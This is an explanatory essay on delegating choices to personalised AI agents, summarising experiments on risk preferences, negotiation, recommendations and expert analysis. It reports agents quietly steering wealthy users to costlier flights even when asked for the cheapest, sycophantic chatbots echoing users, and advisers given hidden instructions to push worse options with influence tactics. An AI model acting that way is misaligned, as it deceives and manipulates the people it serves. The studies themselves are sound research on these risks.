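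Daniel could do something similar by giving the agent $1,000 of his $10,000 and investing the rest himself. If shares then fell by 30%, he would lose $750, compared with $600 if he had invested everything himself and $2,100 if he had given everything to the agent.

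## Delegating to an agent that has been given the user's preferences

When He and colleagues asked people to predict GPT-4o's choices, everyone was predicting the same number, so any lean towards a person's own choice was an error. With a personalised agent, such a lean can be correct. If Daniel's agent has read ten years of his bank statements, it may well invest more cautiously for him than for Ruth, and Daniel would be right to expect this. He is wrong only if he expects the agent to follow his taste more or less closely than it does, which means that his ρ differs from its π in the formula for a personalised agent.

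### Showing an agent your choices or telling it what you want

In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang measured how well an agent can follow a person's taste for risk. Between February and April 2026, American adults recruited through Prolific each made 13 choices, each between two lotteries. With those choices still visible, they then spent at least a minute writing an instruction telling an AI agent how to choose for them in similar problems. Afterwards they made 13 new choices themselves. They didn't know that the researchers would use these to check the agents, so they had no reason to follow their own instructions if they preferred something else.

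Ellis and Huang set up two agents for each participant, both running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. One received her first 13 choices and the other received her instruction, and both then chose for her in the 13 new problems. A random draw decided whether her bonus depended on her own choices or on an agent's, which gave her a reason to write a useful instruction. The analysis covers 267 of the 296 people who finished. Ellis and Huang wanted only instructions that people had written themselves, so they excluded 23 people who had pasted in text. They also excluded six whose instructions contained nothing about their preferences.

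The match rate is the share of a participant's new choices that the agent also made.

| What the agent received | Average match rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the participant | 65% |
| Two of her choices in easy problems | 68% |
| Her written instruction | 71% |
| An instruction that Claude wrote from her 13 choices | 73% |
| Her 13 choices | 74% |

Personalisation therefore made the agents choose more like their principals, but not by much. Out of 13 decisions, the agent that knew nothing about its principal matched about 8.5, the one with the instruction 9.2 and the one with past choices 9.6. The differences look larger if we leave out two easy problems in which one lottery was clearly better and nearly everyone agreed. Assuming the agents got both of these right, the one that knew nothing matched about 59% of the other 11 choices, where people's tastes differ, and the one with past choices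 matched about 70%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

Some of those mismatches are probably unavoidable, because people don't always choose consistently. The experiment never repeated a problem exactly, so it can't show how often participants would have disagreed with themselves. But a standard economic formula for risk preference, fitted to the same 13 choices, matched 75% of the new ones. That is not statistically different from Claude's 74%, so Claude seems to have used the choices about as well as the formula could. Also, a participant who only slightly preferred one lottery loses little when the agent picks the other, but this lowers the match rate as much as a serious mistake would.

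As few as two past choices could be as useful as a written instruction if they came from the five hard problems or the six that Ellis and Huang call behavioural. Two choices from the easy problems were not enough, because almost everyone answers those the same way. The behavioural problems test for a well-known inconsistency. Suppose you prefer a sure $20 to an 80% chance of $30 (the prizes are invented). Both chances are then cut to a quarter, so you must choose between a 25% chance of $20 and a 20% chance of $30. Under expected utility theory, the standard economic account of consistent choice, you should still choose the $20, but many people switch to the $30.

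Participants who often made such switches were harder for both agents to match, especially for the agent with the instruction. The two agents did about equally well for participants who never switched, but the agent with past choices did better by about 7 percentage points for those who switched at all four opportunities. Ellis and Huang suggest that such preferences are harder to put into words. A person who dislikes risk only when a sure payment is available may not know this about herself, though it affects her choices.

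People's writing seems to have been a large part of the problem. Their instructions averaged 239 characters, or about two sentences, and often mentioned the "highest" prize or the "chance" of winning. The instructions that Claude wrote from the same choices averaged 1,546 characters and referred much more often to expected value. An agent given Claude's instructions did about as well as one given the choices themselves, so written instructions can convey the information. The quality of the writing still matters when an AI writes the instructions. When Ellis and Huang repeated the exercise with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, it reached a match rate of 71% with its own instructions and 74% with Claude's.

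### Whether people knew which agent suited them

Before making their new choices, participants chose which of the two agents could act for them in one of the four sets of choices that might determine their bonus. For 27% of participants, the two agents were equally accurate. Of the rest, 56% had picked the more accurate agent, which is not significantly more than the 50% expected from guessing. Always picking the agent with past choices, which requires no self-knowledge, would have been right 62% of the time.

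This result is weaker evidence of poor judgement than it seems. The two agents disagreed on only about three of the 13 problems, so a single problem often decided which agent counted as better. Even a participant who knew which agent generally matched her preferences better would sometimes have picked the one that scored lower. Also, with about 195 people in the comparison, the true share who pick the better agent could be anywhere from 49% to 63%.

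Participants guessed how many of their choices each agent would match, and earned 25 cents for each correct guess. Most picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but their expectations were inaccurate. Those who picked the agent given the instruction thought, on average, that it was more accurate than the other, when it was actually less accurate. Those who picked the agent given past choices were right that it was more accurate, but greatly overestimated the difference.

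Many real agents will have both a user's past choices and her instruction, and the two may conflict. When the agent given past choices disagreed with the agent given the instruction, the published figures imply that the first was right about 57% of the time and the second about 43%. But when Ellis and Huang gave the models both, Claude followed the instruction in 67% of such cases and GPT-5.4 in 49%. A careless instruction may therefore outweigh good evidence about what the user wants, to a degree that depends on the model.

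None of this tests self-projection directly. A participant who expects an agent to match ten of her choices has said how similar she thinks it is, but not what she thinks it will choose. To test self-projection, the researchers would have had to ask her to predict the agent's choice in each problem, then compare her prediction with her own choice and the agent's. For GPT-4o, the correct self-projection slope was zero. Here it would be the slope relating the agent's actual choices to hers, and only the excess over that slope would be an error.

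### The same goal, different instructions

If people differ in how well they write instructions, their agents' results will differ even when they all want the same thing. Imas, Lee and Misra showed this in *Agentic Interactions* (2025), where participants wrote instructions for an AI agent that bargained with other participants' agents over a used 2020 Toyota Camry. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000, and the buyer could get a similar one from a dealer for $22,000, so any price in between left both better off. At $21,000, for example, the seller would gain $3,000 and the buyer $1,000.

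Everyone wrote instructions for both roles and earned a larger bonus when their agents gained more. Participants could run as many trial negotiations as they liked before submitting their final instructions. Because they all had the same goal, differences in taste, such as Ruth's and Daniel's attitudes to risk, should not have affected the results. If the agents were neutral tools, the results would have varied only because of randomness in the LLM's replies.

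Results varied at least as much as when people negotiated with each other directly. Participants' personal characteristics accounted for about 17% of the variation, although the agents had no information about them except the instructions they had written. A numerical summary of the instructions' wording accounted for 63%. Imas and colleagues found that using better models made little difference. They call the ability to get an agent to pursue one's goal "machine fluency" and warn that it could become a new source of inequality.

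*Agentic Interactions* reports that principals' gender and personality helped to predict their agents' results, but sometimes in the opposite direction from in-person negotiations. A participant who expected her agent to bargain as she does could therefore have been wrong, even though her personality influenced the outcome. Unlike agents that treat everyone alike, these agents produced results that differed between principals, but partly because some principals were better at writing instructions, a difference nobody wants an agent to reproduce.

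Instructions mattered less in *Project Deal*, a marketplace that Anthropic set up for its own staff. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agents to negotiate. The agents then traded the employees' real belongings, with a budget of $100 per employee. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal* reports that telling an agent to negotiate aggressively had no significant effect on whether an item sold or on its price. The choice of model did matter, and a broken folding bicycle sold for $65 with Opus, Anthropic's larger model, but $38 with the smaller Haiku.

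The two experiments may disagree because Anthropic built its agents from interviews, which probably evened out differences in how well people write instructions. Its sample of 69 people was also small for detecting an effect on prices. Employees with the weaker model rated their deals about as fair as the others did, and they had no way to see what a better agent would have got for them.

### Feeling well represented

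People might judge a personalised agent better if they had helped make it. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, worked with 12 people in the UK to build agents that would represent them on questions about home energy. Each first filled in a survey about their values, personality, household and home. GPT-5 used the answers to write a description of the person, which formed the basis of the agent. In an interview of about an hour, participants corrected the description and added what they thought was missing, such as a health condition that made a cold house dangerous. They then answered three test questions and saw how the agent had answered them. If the answers clearly differed, the software revised the description using the participant's comments, and the agent tried again.

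Afterwards the participants and their agents separately answered a survey about five new energy scenarios. The participants did not see their agents' answers. Ten of the 12 strongly agreed that their agent did a good job of representing their preferences, one agreed somewhat and one strongly disagreed.

The match between the two sets of answers was much more mixed. Some agents always took the same side as their principal, while at least one almost always took a different side. There was only one case where one was strongly in favour and the other strongly against, but milder disagreements were common and followed a pattern. People sometimes chose neither side, but the agents always chose one and gave "strong" answers more often. In the interviews, one woman had already complained that her agent missed her "50/50 grey area view".

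In one scenario, the proposal was to charge electric cars more slowly when little renewable power was available. Whenever a person and their agent took opposite sides, the person opposed the proposal and the agent supported it. The participants worried about needing the car in an emergency. Their agents, which had no information about how the participants used their cars, wrote about benefits to the electricity grid and referred to the person's "core values".

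Agents agreed most with their own participants on questions where the participants also agreed with each other. Agreement on those questions is poor evidence of personalisation, because an agent with no information about any participant might have given the same answers. Participants could not have noticed this, because each saw only their own agent.

In Fell's view, participants could not see that the agents as a group gave more uniform and more decisive answers than the people they represented. He does not conclude that the agents were worse than people thought, because the survey cannot provide a true preference against which to judge the agents' answers. Most people have no settled opinion about how fast a stranger's car should charge, and might answer differently a week later. With 12 participants, one model and one unfamiliar subject, he did no statistical tests, and he presents the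 numbers as a description of this group only.

Fell suggests several reasons why people became so confident. They had tested the agent on only a few questions and had usually seen it corrected until it agreed with them. People also tend to accept vague, flattering descriptions as personal, as they do with horoscopes (the Barnum effect), and to overvalue things they helped to make (the IKEA effect). He calls this combination an "overtrust engine". The study did not vary any of these factors, so it cannot show which mattered.

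Self-projection may also have contributed, but participants rated how well the agent represented them rather than predicting its answers. Some also changed their minds. One man who opposed automatic control of his appliances read his agent's answer and realised that he objected only to control by another company. He ended up agreeing with his agent because his own view had moved towards its answer. The model of delegation by He and colleagues does not account for such changes because it treats a person's taste as fixed. If people adopt their agents' opinions, an initially false belief that the agent thinks as they do can become true.

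### An agent that responds to the wrong thing

An agent can also use what it knows about a user to make a choice that suits them less. In an experiment by Priyanshu and colleagues, agents recommended more expensive flights and insurance to wealthier users. To find out what the agents were responding to, the researchers invented 32 users, all called Alex, by combining two versions of each of five characteristics: finances, job, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Every Alex made the same requests and the agents chose from the same list of 200 options, so the recommendations could differ only because of chance or what an agent had learned about the user.

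Blocking access to financial information removed most of the difference between rich and poor users. Blocking other kinds of information left the difference largely intact and sometimes increased it. With GPT-5.5, for example, hiding the user's job increased the gap in insurance premiums from $122 to $171 a month.

Agents that could read more about a user sometimes based their recommendations less on the user's wealth. When Claude Opus 4.8 could open only two emails, the flights it recommended to wealthy users cost $248 more on average than those it recommended to poor users. With the whole inbox available, the gap was $59. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same pattern. When limited to two emails, it nearly always opened the two about money, and the rest of the inbox apparently diluted their influence.

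Compared with an agent that knew nothing about its users, the agents in the experiment recommended flights that cost $85 more for wealthy users and $51 less for poor ones. Priyanshu and colleagues accept that a price gap does not by itself show harm, because many wealthy people do want better seats. But wealth is only a rough guide to taste. Suppose Daniel earns a large salary but wants to spend less on flights than the average person. Personalisation makes his agent spend more. In the formula for a personalised agent, its π is below zero for him, and he would have been better off if it had never read his emails.

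The case is clearer when the user states a goal. Asked for the cheapest flight, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended options averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones, a gap of $208. The gap was only about $20 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, although Opus had the largest average gap of any model across all kinds of request. A price limit in dollars worked more reliably than a plain instruction, removing most of the gap for nearly all the capable models. The agents rarely mentioned that they had weighed price against anything else, so a user would have had little reason to suspect it.

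These figures are averages over the five options an agent listed each time. A user can still choose the cheapest flight from that list, unless they have let the agent book for them. The invented users were also either clearly rich or clearly in financial trouble, which probably made their wealth easier to detect than it would be from most people's inboxes.

### Human advisers project too

Research on investment records by Foerster and colleagues (2017) and Linnainmaa and colleagues (2021) found that human financial advisers steer clients towards the funds they hold themselves. In *Financial advice behavior*, Baeckström and Matkovskyy (2025) compared human advisers with LLMs, using a survey that 190 private-banking advisers in Western Europe completed in late 2019 and early 2020. The advisers had an average of about 11 years of experience and 39 clients each.

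The advisers reported holding about 41% of their own portfolios in shares, compared with 28% for their clients. Advisers who held more shares themselves tended to have clients who held more, though they did not simply copy their own portfolios. If one adviser's shareholding was one standard deviation higher than another's, her clients' tended to be 0.3 standard deviations higher. This relationship has the same form as the self-projection slope, and it was weaker among older and more experienced advisers.

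Client portfolios alone can't prove projection, because clients who like risk may look for advisers who do too. The survey therefore also described the same ten fictional clients to everyone and asked advisers to recommend one of seven portfolios, from the safest to the riskiest, for each client. Advisers who took more risk with their own money were more likely to recommend the riskiest portfolios. Their own holdings did not have this effect on recommendations of safer portfolios, so projection was weaker here than in the reports about real clients.

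Baeckström and Matkovskyy then gave the same ten cases to ChatGPT and Gemini. Because an LLM has no savings of its own, they tested whether it would project someone else's portfolio onto the client. They ran the cases with and without a human adviser's personal details and portfolio in the prompt. With this information, Gemini's recommendations leaned strongly towards the adviser's portfolio, particularly for the riskiest recommendations, while ChatGPT's hardly did. An agent could therefore pick up the preferences of someone other than the person it acts for, for instance if a bank's software gives it notes about the adviser who handles the account.

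Without the advisers' details, both models recommended safer portfolios than the humans did. On the scale from 1 to 7, the advisers averaged 3.68, ChatGPT was 0.19 lower and Gemini 1.15 lower. Under the market forecasts that Baeckström and Matkovskyy used, each step down the scale lowers expected return by about one percentage point a year and reduces risk over ten years only a little. Baeckström and Matkovskyy regard this caution as a fault in the models. But the human average is not a neutral standard, because the advisers hold more shares than their clients do and their advice leans towards their own portfolios.

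## Whether experience, information or design corrects the belief

Human financial advisers with more experience rely less on their own portfolios when they invest for clients. If people learned about AI agents in the same way, self-projection would fade as agents became familiar. To look for signs of this in their GPT-4o experiment, He and colleagues asked the 300 participants how often they used generative AI, which products they had tried and whether they paid for any. They also timed every prediction. They put the nine tasks on a scale of 0 to 100 and compared self-projection slopes across groups. In the table, a negative number means less projection.

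| Comparison | Difference in slope | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uses AI at least two days a week | −0.056 | −0.16 to 0.05 |
| Pays for an AI product | −0.001 | −0.14 to 0.14 |
| Has ever used a text chatbot such as ChatGPT | +0.082 | 0.00 to 0.16 |
| Took longer than most people on that prediction | −0.055 | −0.10 to −0.01 |
| Took longer than on most of their own predictions | −0.048 | −0.12 to 0.02 |

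A typical slope is about 0.4, so the interval for frequent users rules out a reduction in self-projection of more than about 40% from regular use, but not a reduction of a third. The interval is a little too narrow, because the calculation treats one person's nine predictions as unrelated and rests on only nine tasks. The usual correction for so few tasks widens it to about −0.18 to 0.06. With this correction, the increase among people who had used a chatbot is also compatible with zero.

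The groups were also very unequal in size. Judging by the published averages, only about 30 participants paid for AI and about 30 had never used a text chatbot. The threshold for a frequent user was low, at two days a week, and in January 2025 hardly anyone can have had much practice letting an agent make financial choices. The comparison therefore measures familiarity with chatbots more than experience of delegation.

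The individual tasks show no clearer pattern. Frequent users projected more than others in the wager with a 35% chance of winning (a slope of 0.51 against 0.24) and less in the guessing game (0.29 against 0.52). Paying users projected more than others in the guessing game. Dividing the participants in five ways on each of nine tasks gives 45 differences. Five of these are significant at the 5% level, compared with about two expected by chance, and they point in different directions.

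Experience did not make people more accurate either. Frequent users' average error was 0.1 points smaller than other participants', and the data rule out an improvement of more than about 3 points, compared with a typical error of over 30. People who agreed that AI decides much as humans do were slightly more accurate about GPT-4o, by 2.8 points, which is odd because that opinion itself sounds like anthropomorphic projection. They may have been lucky, since they also predicted larger gifts (21 tokens more in the 300-token game) and GPT-4o happened to be generous.

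Slower predictions followed people's own choices a little less, by about a seventh of the typical slope. But participants set their own pace, so a slow answer may come from a more careful person or from someone who asked a chatbot. In the second experiment, on other people's choices, slow and fast predictions had nearly the same slope.

### Why using an agent may teach little

The participants received no feedback on their predictions. Daniel would get some, mostly from his investment results. He expects his agent to put 46% of his $10,000 in shares, but it puts in 70%. If shares rise by 5%, he gains $350 instead of the $230 he expected, and few people would investigate an extra $120. If shares fall by 30%, he loses $2,100, and he can work out what the agent did by looking up how far the market fell. So he would learn of his mistake mainly in bad years, after he has lost money.

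People may fail to notice even a result that everyone would agree is poor. In the marketplace where Claude agents traded employees' belongings, people with the weaker model got worse prices than those with the stronger one, but the two groups found their own deals about equally fair. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that, of 28 people who had used both models in different runs, 17 preferred the run with the stronger model and 11 the other, a split that could easily be due to chance. Everyone in that market wanted a good price, so what people failed to notice was a difference in ability. A difference in taste should be harder to notice, because people can't detect it by comparing prices.

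Much of people's experience with AI is also the wrong kind to correct the belief. Someone who has used a chatbot every day to draft emails has seen hundreds of samples of its prose but may never have seen how it trades risk against return.

### Generalising about ability and about taste

How well a person does one task is often a good guide to how well they will do another. Someone who can solve a differential equation can almost certainly add fractions. Studies in 2024 by Vafa and colleagues and by Dreyfuss and Raux showed that the same reasoning misleads people about LLMs, and the mistakes can be harmful. In a 2023 experiment by Dell'Acqua and co-authors, access to GPT-4 could make management consultants perform worse on tasks that looked much like ones it did well.

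People can make the same mistake about preferences. If a person staked only 12 of 100 tokens in the 35%-chance wager, you would expect her to be fairly cautious in the 200-token wager too. GPT-4o staked 12% of its tokens in the first and 62% in the second, while the average participant staked 32% and 46%. It also gave large gifts in the dictator game, which would have led you to expect cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but it nearly always defected. Someone who studied one of its choices and reasoned as she would about a friend could have predicted the next less accurately than if she had seen none.

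A developer can publish the share of flights an agent books correctly, and that figure is equally useful to every customer. But no single score can describe how well an agent matches each customer's taste, because an agent that puts 70% into shares suits Ruth but not Daniel. Reviews have the same weakness. If Ruth gives the agent five stars, Daniel learns that it works, and he may wrongly conclude that it would suit him.

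People also revise their beliefs about ability slowly. In the experiment with grammar, travel and image questions, they revised them by only about half as much as Bayes's rule prescribes. Dreyfuss and Raux report ways to regulate how strongly people project human difficulty onto an AI, but only for questions with factual answers, and He and colleagues leave open how to do the same for self-projection.

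### Agreement that looks like shared taste

Some experience could make the belief worse, because chatbots are often sycophantic. In conversation, for instance, the model in Maier and colleagues' experiment suggested giving far less to charity than it gave when the researchers asked it directly.

A small calculation shows how this could mislead Daniel. He tells an assistant that he keeps 20% of his savings in shares and asks whether that is sensible. Beforehand, he thinks it as likely as not that the assistant leans towards caution as he does. Suppose a cautious assistant would agree with him 95% of the time, and a bold one would agree 20% of the time if it were candid but 85% of the time if it were sycophantic. (The numbers are invented.) After one "yes", Bayes's rule gives

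candid: 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.20) = 83%

sycophantic: 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.85) = 53%

If Daniel assumes the assistant is candid, he becomes fairly confident, though he has learned almost nothing from its answer. If he counted five such conversations as separate evidence, he would be more than 99.9% sure when he should be 64% sure. He could protect himself by asking the assistant what it would do before he mentions his own figure. Maier and colleagues did roughly this with their direct question.

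Being pleased with an AI's help does little to protect people from bad advice. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes a randomised experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues. The 233 participants rated four options in everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend, before and after consulting an AI adviser. Some advisers were neutral. Others had a hidden instruction to promote an option the researchers had designed to be worse, and some of these also had a set of established influence tactics to use.

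The misaligned advisers multiplied the odds of preferring a worse option by roughly five to eight. In the financial scenarios, the shift was as large as 38 percentage points. Participants noticed something, but most still called the misaligned advisers helpful in those scenarios: 86.8% and 78.9% for the two kinds, compared with 97.5% for the neutral adviser. An ordinary agent has no hidden instruction to mislead, so the size of the shift doesn't carry over to Daniel's case. But the ratings are a reason not to treat satisfaction as a sign of a good match.

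### When the person moves towards the agent

In the model of projection, people have fixed tastes and mistaken beliefs about the AI's tastes. An experiment that Anthropic published in October 2026 suggests that the person's own choice can also change. For *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of policies or treatments. Each participant spent about an hour working with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on data from a fictional farming cooperative. They had to estimate an advice programme's effect on farms and recommend whether to extend or end it.

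The work involved four analytical decisions on which competent analysts could differ. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists them:

- whether to measure crop yield per hectare or yield per unit of operating cost
- whether to adjust for differences in the farms' levels or compare how they changed over time
- whether to assess all member farms or only those enrolled in the programme
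- whether to count every farm equally or weight it by production

A coin flip determined which option the participant's agent would favour for each decision and for the final recommendation. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for that option, never to falsify data, and to change its view if the data clearly contradicted it.

Participants chose an option in 86% of the analytical decisions when the agent favoured it and in about 14% when it didn't, a difference of 72 percentage points. The direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 points, and could be due to chance (p = 0.069). However, in an exploratory analysis, the coin flips for the four analytical decisions alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

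Afterwards, more than half the participants rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, some of them nearly word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. They had either lost track of where the reasons came from or saw no need to say, but they hadn't forgotten the analysis, since most could accurately recall what they had decided.

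A coin flip decided which side the agent took, so it had a 50% chance of matching whatever the analyst would have chosen alone. After an hour's work, the match was 86%. The other 36 percentage points came from the collaboration, but to the analyst they would look like evidence that she and the agent think alike. If she had believed this from the start, the experience would have confirmed it.

This doesn't show that people give up settled tastes so easily. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, notes that the agent stated its position first in 77% of decisions, when many participants probably had no opinion yet. They knew the methods but were new to the subject, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience as analysts. In 39% of decisions they neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Daniel already has an opinion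 about losing money. But participants who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. That was 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed, which implies a rate of about 7% when it agreed.

The analysts also had good reason to rely on the agent. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in the method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 to 65 minutes. Users who trust an agent because it writes sound code may also trust it with choices where soundness isn't the issue. Research experience, expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably change the effect, but with 50 people the study could have detected only a large difference.

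Whether Daniel is worse off after moving towards the agent's plan depends on why he moved. Suppose he wanted 20% in shares, sees the agent's plan of 70%, reads its reasons and settles on 60%. The gap between them shrinks from 50 points to 10. He has gained if he learned that he had overestimated the danger of shares. But if he merely went along, he loses $1,800 in the year shares fall by 30%, when he could have lost $600. Herdagdelen and colleagues acknowledge that the trial cannot distinguish persuasion from going along. Its result still means that comparing a principal's choice with her agent's is of little use unless someone records her choice before she sees the agent's.

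It also weakens the case for letting people edit an agent's plan. Editing works in the delegation model because the principal keeps her own taste and adjusts the plan towards it. An analyst who adopts the plan's reasoning no longer has a separate view to adjust the plan towards.

A model's default leanings could have a wider effect. KIberblick reports that when the agent was not assigned a side, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If thousands of people work with one model and each moves towards its choices, the average human choice will move too, and measured anthropomorphic projection will shrink without anyone learning anything about AI.

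### Remedies and the evidence for them

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested any method for correcting people's predictions of an AI's tastes. The case for each remedy therefore has to rest on related research and on what the delegation model implies.

The most direct correction is to show people some of the agent's choices before they delegate. In the earlier example with both kinds of projection, Daniel uses the agent because he expects it to miss his preferred share by 26 points, and he would miss by 30 on average if he acted by default. The agent will actually miss by 50. Suppose sample choices move his belief only halfway to the truth, in line with the slow learning about ability. He then expects a miss of 38 points and stops delegating. Moving just over a sixth of the way would have been enough. Ruth, who expects a miss of 16 points when the truth is 10, would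 revise her estimate to 13 and use the agent more. A general warning that AI may not share your preferences would make Daniel more cautious, but it would also drive Ruth further from an agent that suits her.

The closest thing to evidence that seeing an AI's answers helps people predict it comes from an unplanned comparison in the experiment by He and colleagues. The 33 participants who copied text, and may have asked a chatbot, made errors about GPT-4o that were about 15% smaller than those of similar participants. They also did better on both Gemini models, though not on GPT-4o-mini. However, the experiment did not assign them to copy, and if all 33 had seen and repeated GPT-4o's answers, their errors would have been close to zero. Samples of an AI's answers also have to resemble the decision at hand, in the kind of choice as well as the amount at stake.

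An agent could instead ask the user when the choice is close. This makes her belief matter less, though it doesn't correct it. In the delegation model, if an otherwise unbiased agent estimates her taste with an error of variance *v*, her average loss is *v*. A question that reveals her taste removes this loss but takes effort equivalent to a loss of *a*, so the agent should ask whenever *v* is greater than *a*.

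"Close" has to mean that users would disagree about the choice. For example, an agent might have to choose between a sure $900 and a coin flip that pays $2,000 or nothing. An agent that maximises the average payoff would rate the flip clearly better, at $1,000, and take it without asking the user. But a user who values the flip at $600 would want the sure $900.

Ellis and Huang's results give this some support, because two past choices from hard problems helped their agents about as much as a whole written instruction. A 2023 system by Noti and Chen, cited by He and colleagues, gives advice only when the advice is likely to help. This led to better human decisions than constant advice. Neither study tested an agent that hands a choice back to its user. How the agent asks would also matter. Anthropic's trial suggests that a question that comes with a recommendation is a poor way to find out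 what someone wants. Herdagdelen and colleagues propose that agents ask for the user's view first, or make the best case for every option, but tested neither.

Rethink Priorities, the research organisation behind *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, proposes matching users to one of a few stated risk profiles. A few may be enough. Suppose tastes follow a bell curve, the developer places the profiles as well as possible, and everyone gets the nearest one. A standard result from signal processing, where engineers round continuous signals to a few levels, then gives the average squared mismatch that remains:

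| Number of profiles | Mismatch remaining |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 3 | 19% |
| 4 | 12% |
| 5 | 8% |

With three profiles, one sits at the average and the other two sit 1.2 standard deviations above and below it. The middle profile covers 46% of people. How much this reduces the mismatch depends on sorting people correctly. If the random error in the answers used for sorting is as large as the real differences between people, three profiles leave 74% of the mismatch instead of 19%. This is a serious concern because people's choices in simple gambles are noisy. Asking more questions would reduce the noise, but it would also add back some of the effort that delegation was meant to save.

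Profiles could also show people what to expect, if they specify what the agent will do. Given a label such as "balanced", Daniel might imagine 30% in shares and Ruth 70%, much as students who thought about wearing a sandwich board pictured different passers-by. The description "about half your savings in shares in an ordinary year" gives them both the same number to compare with their own.
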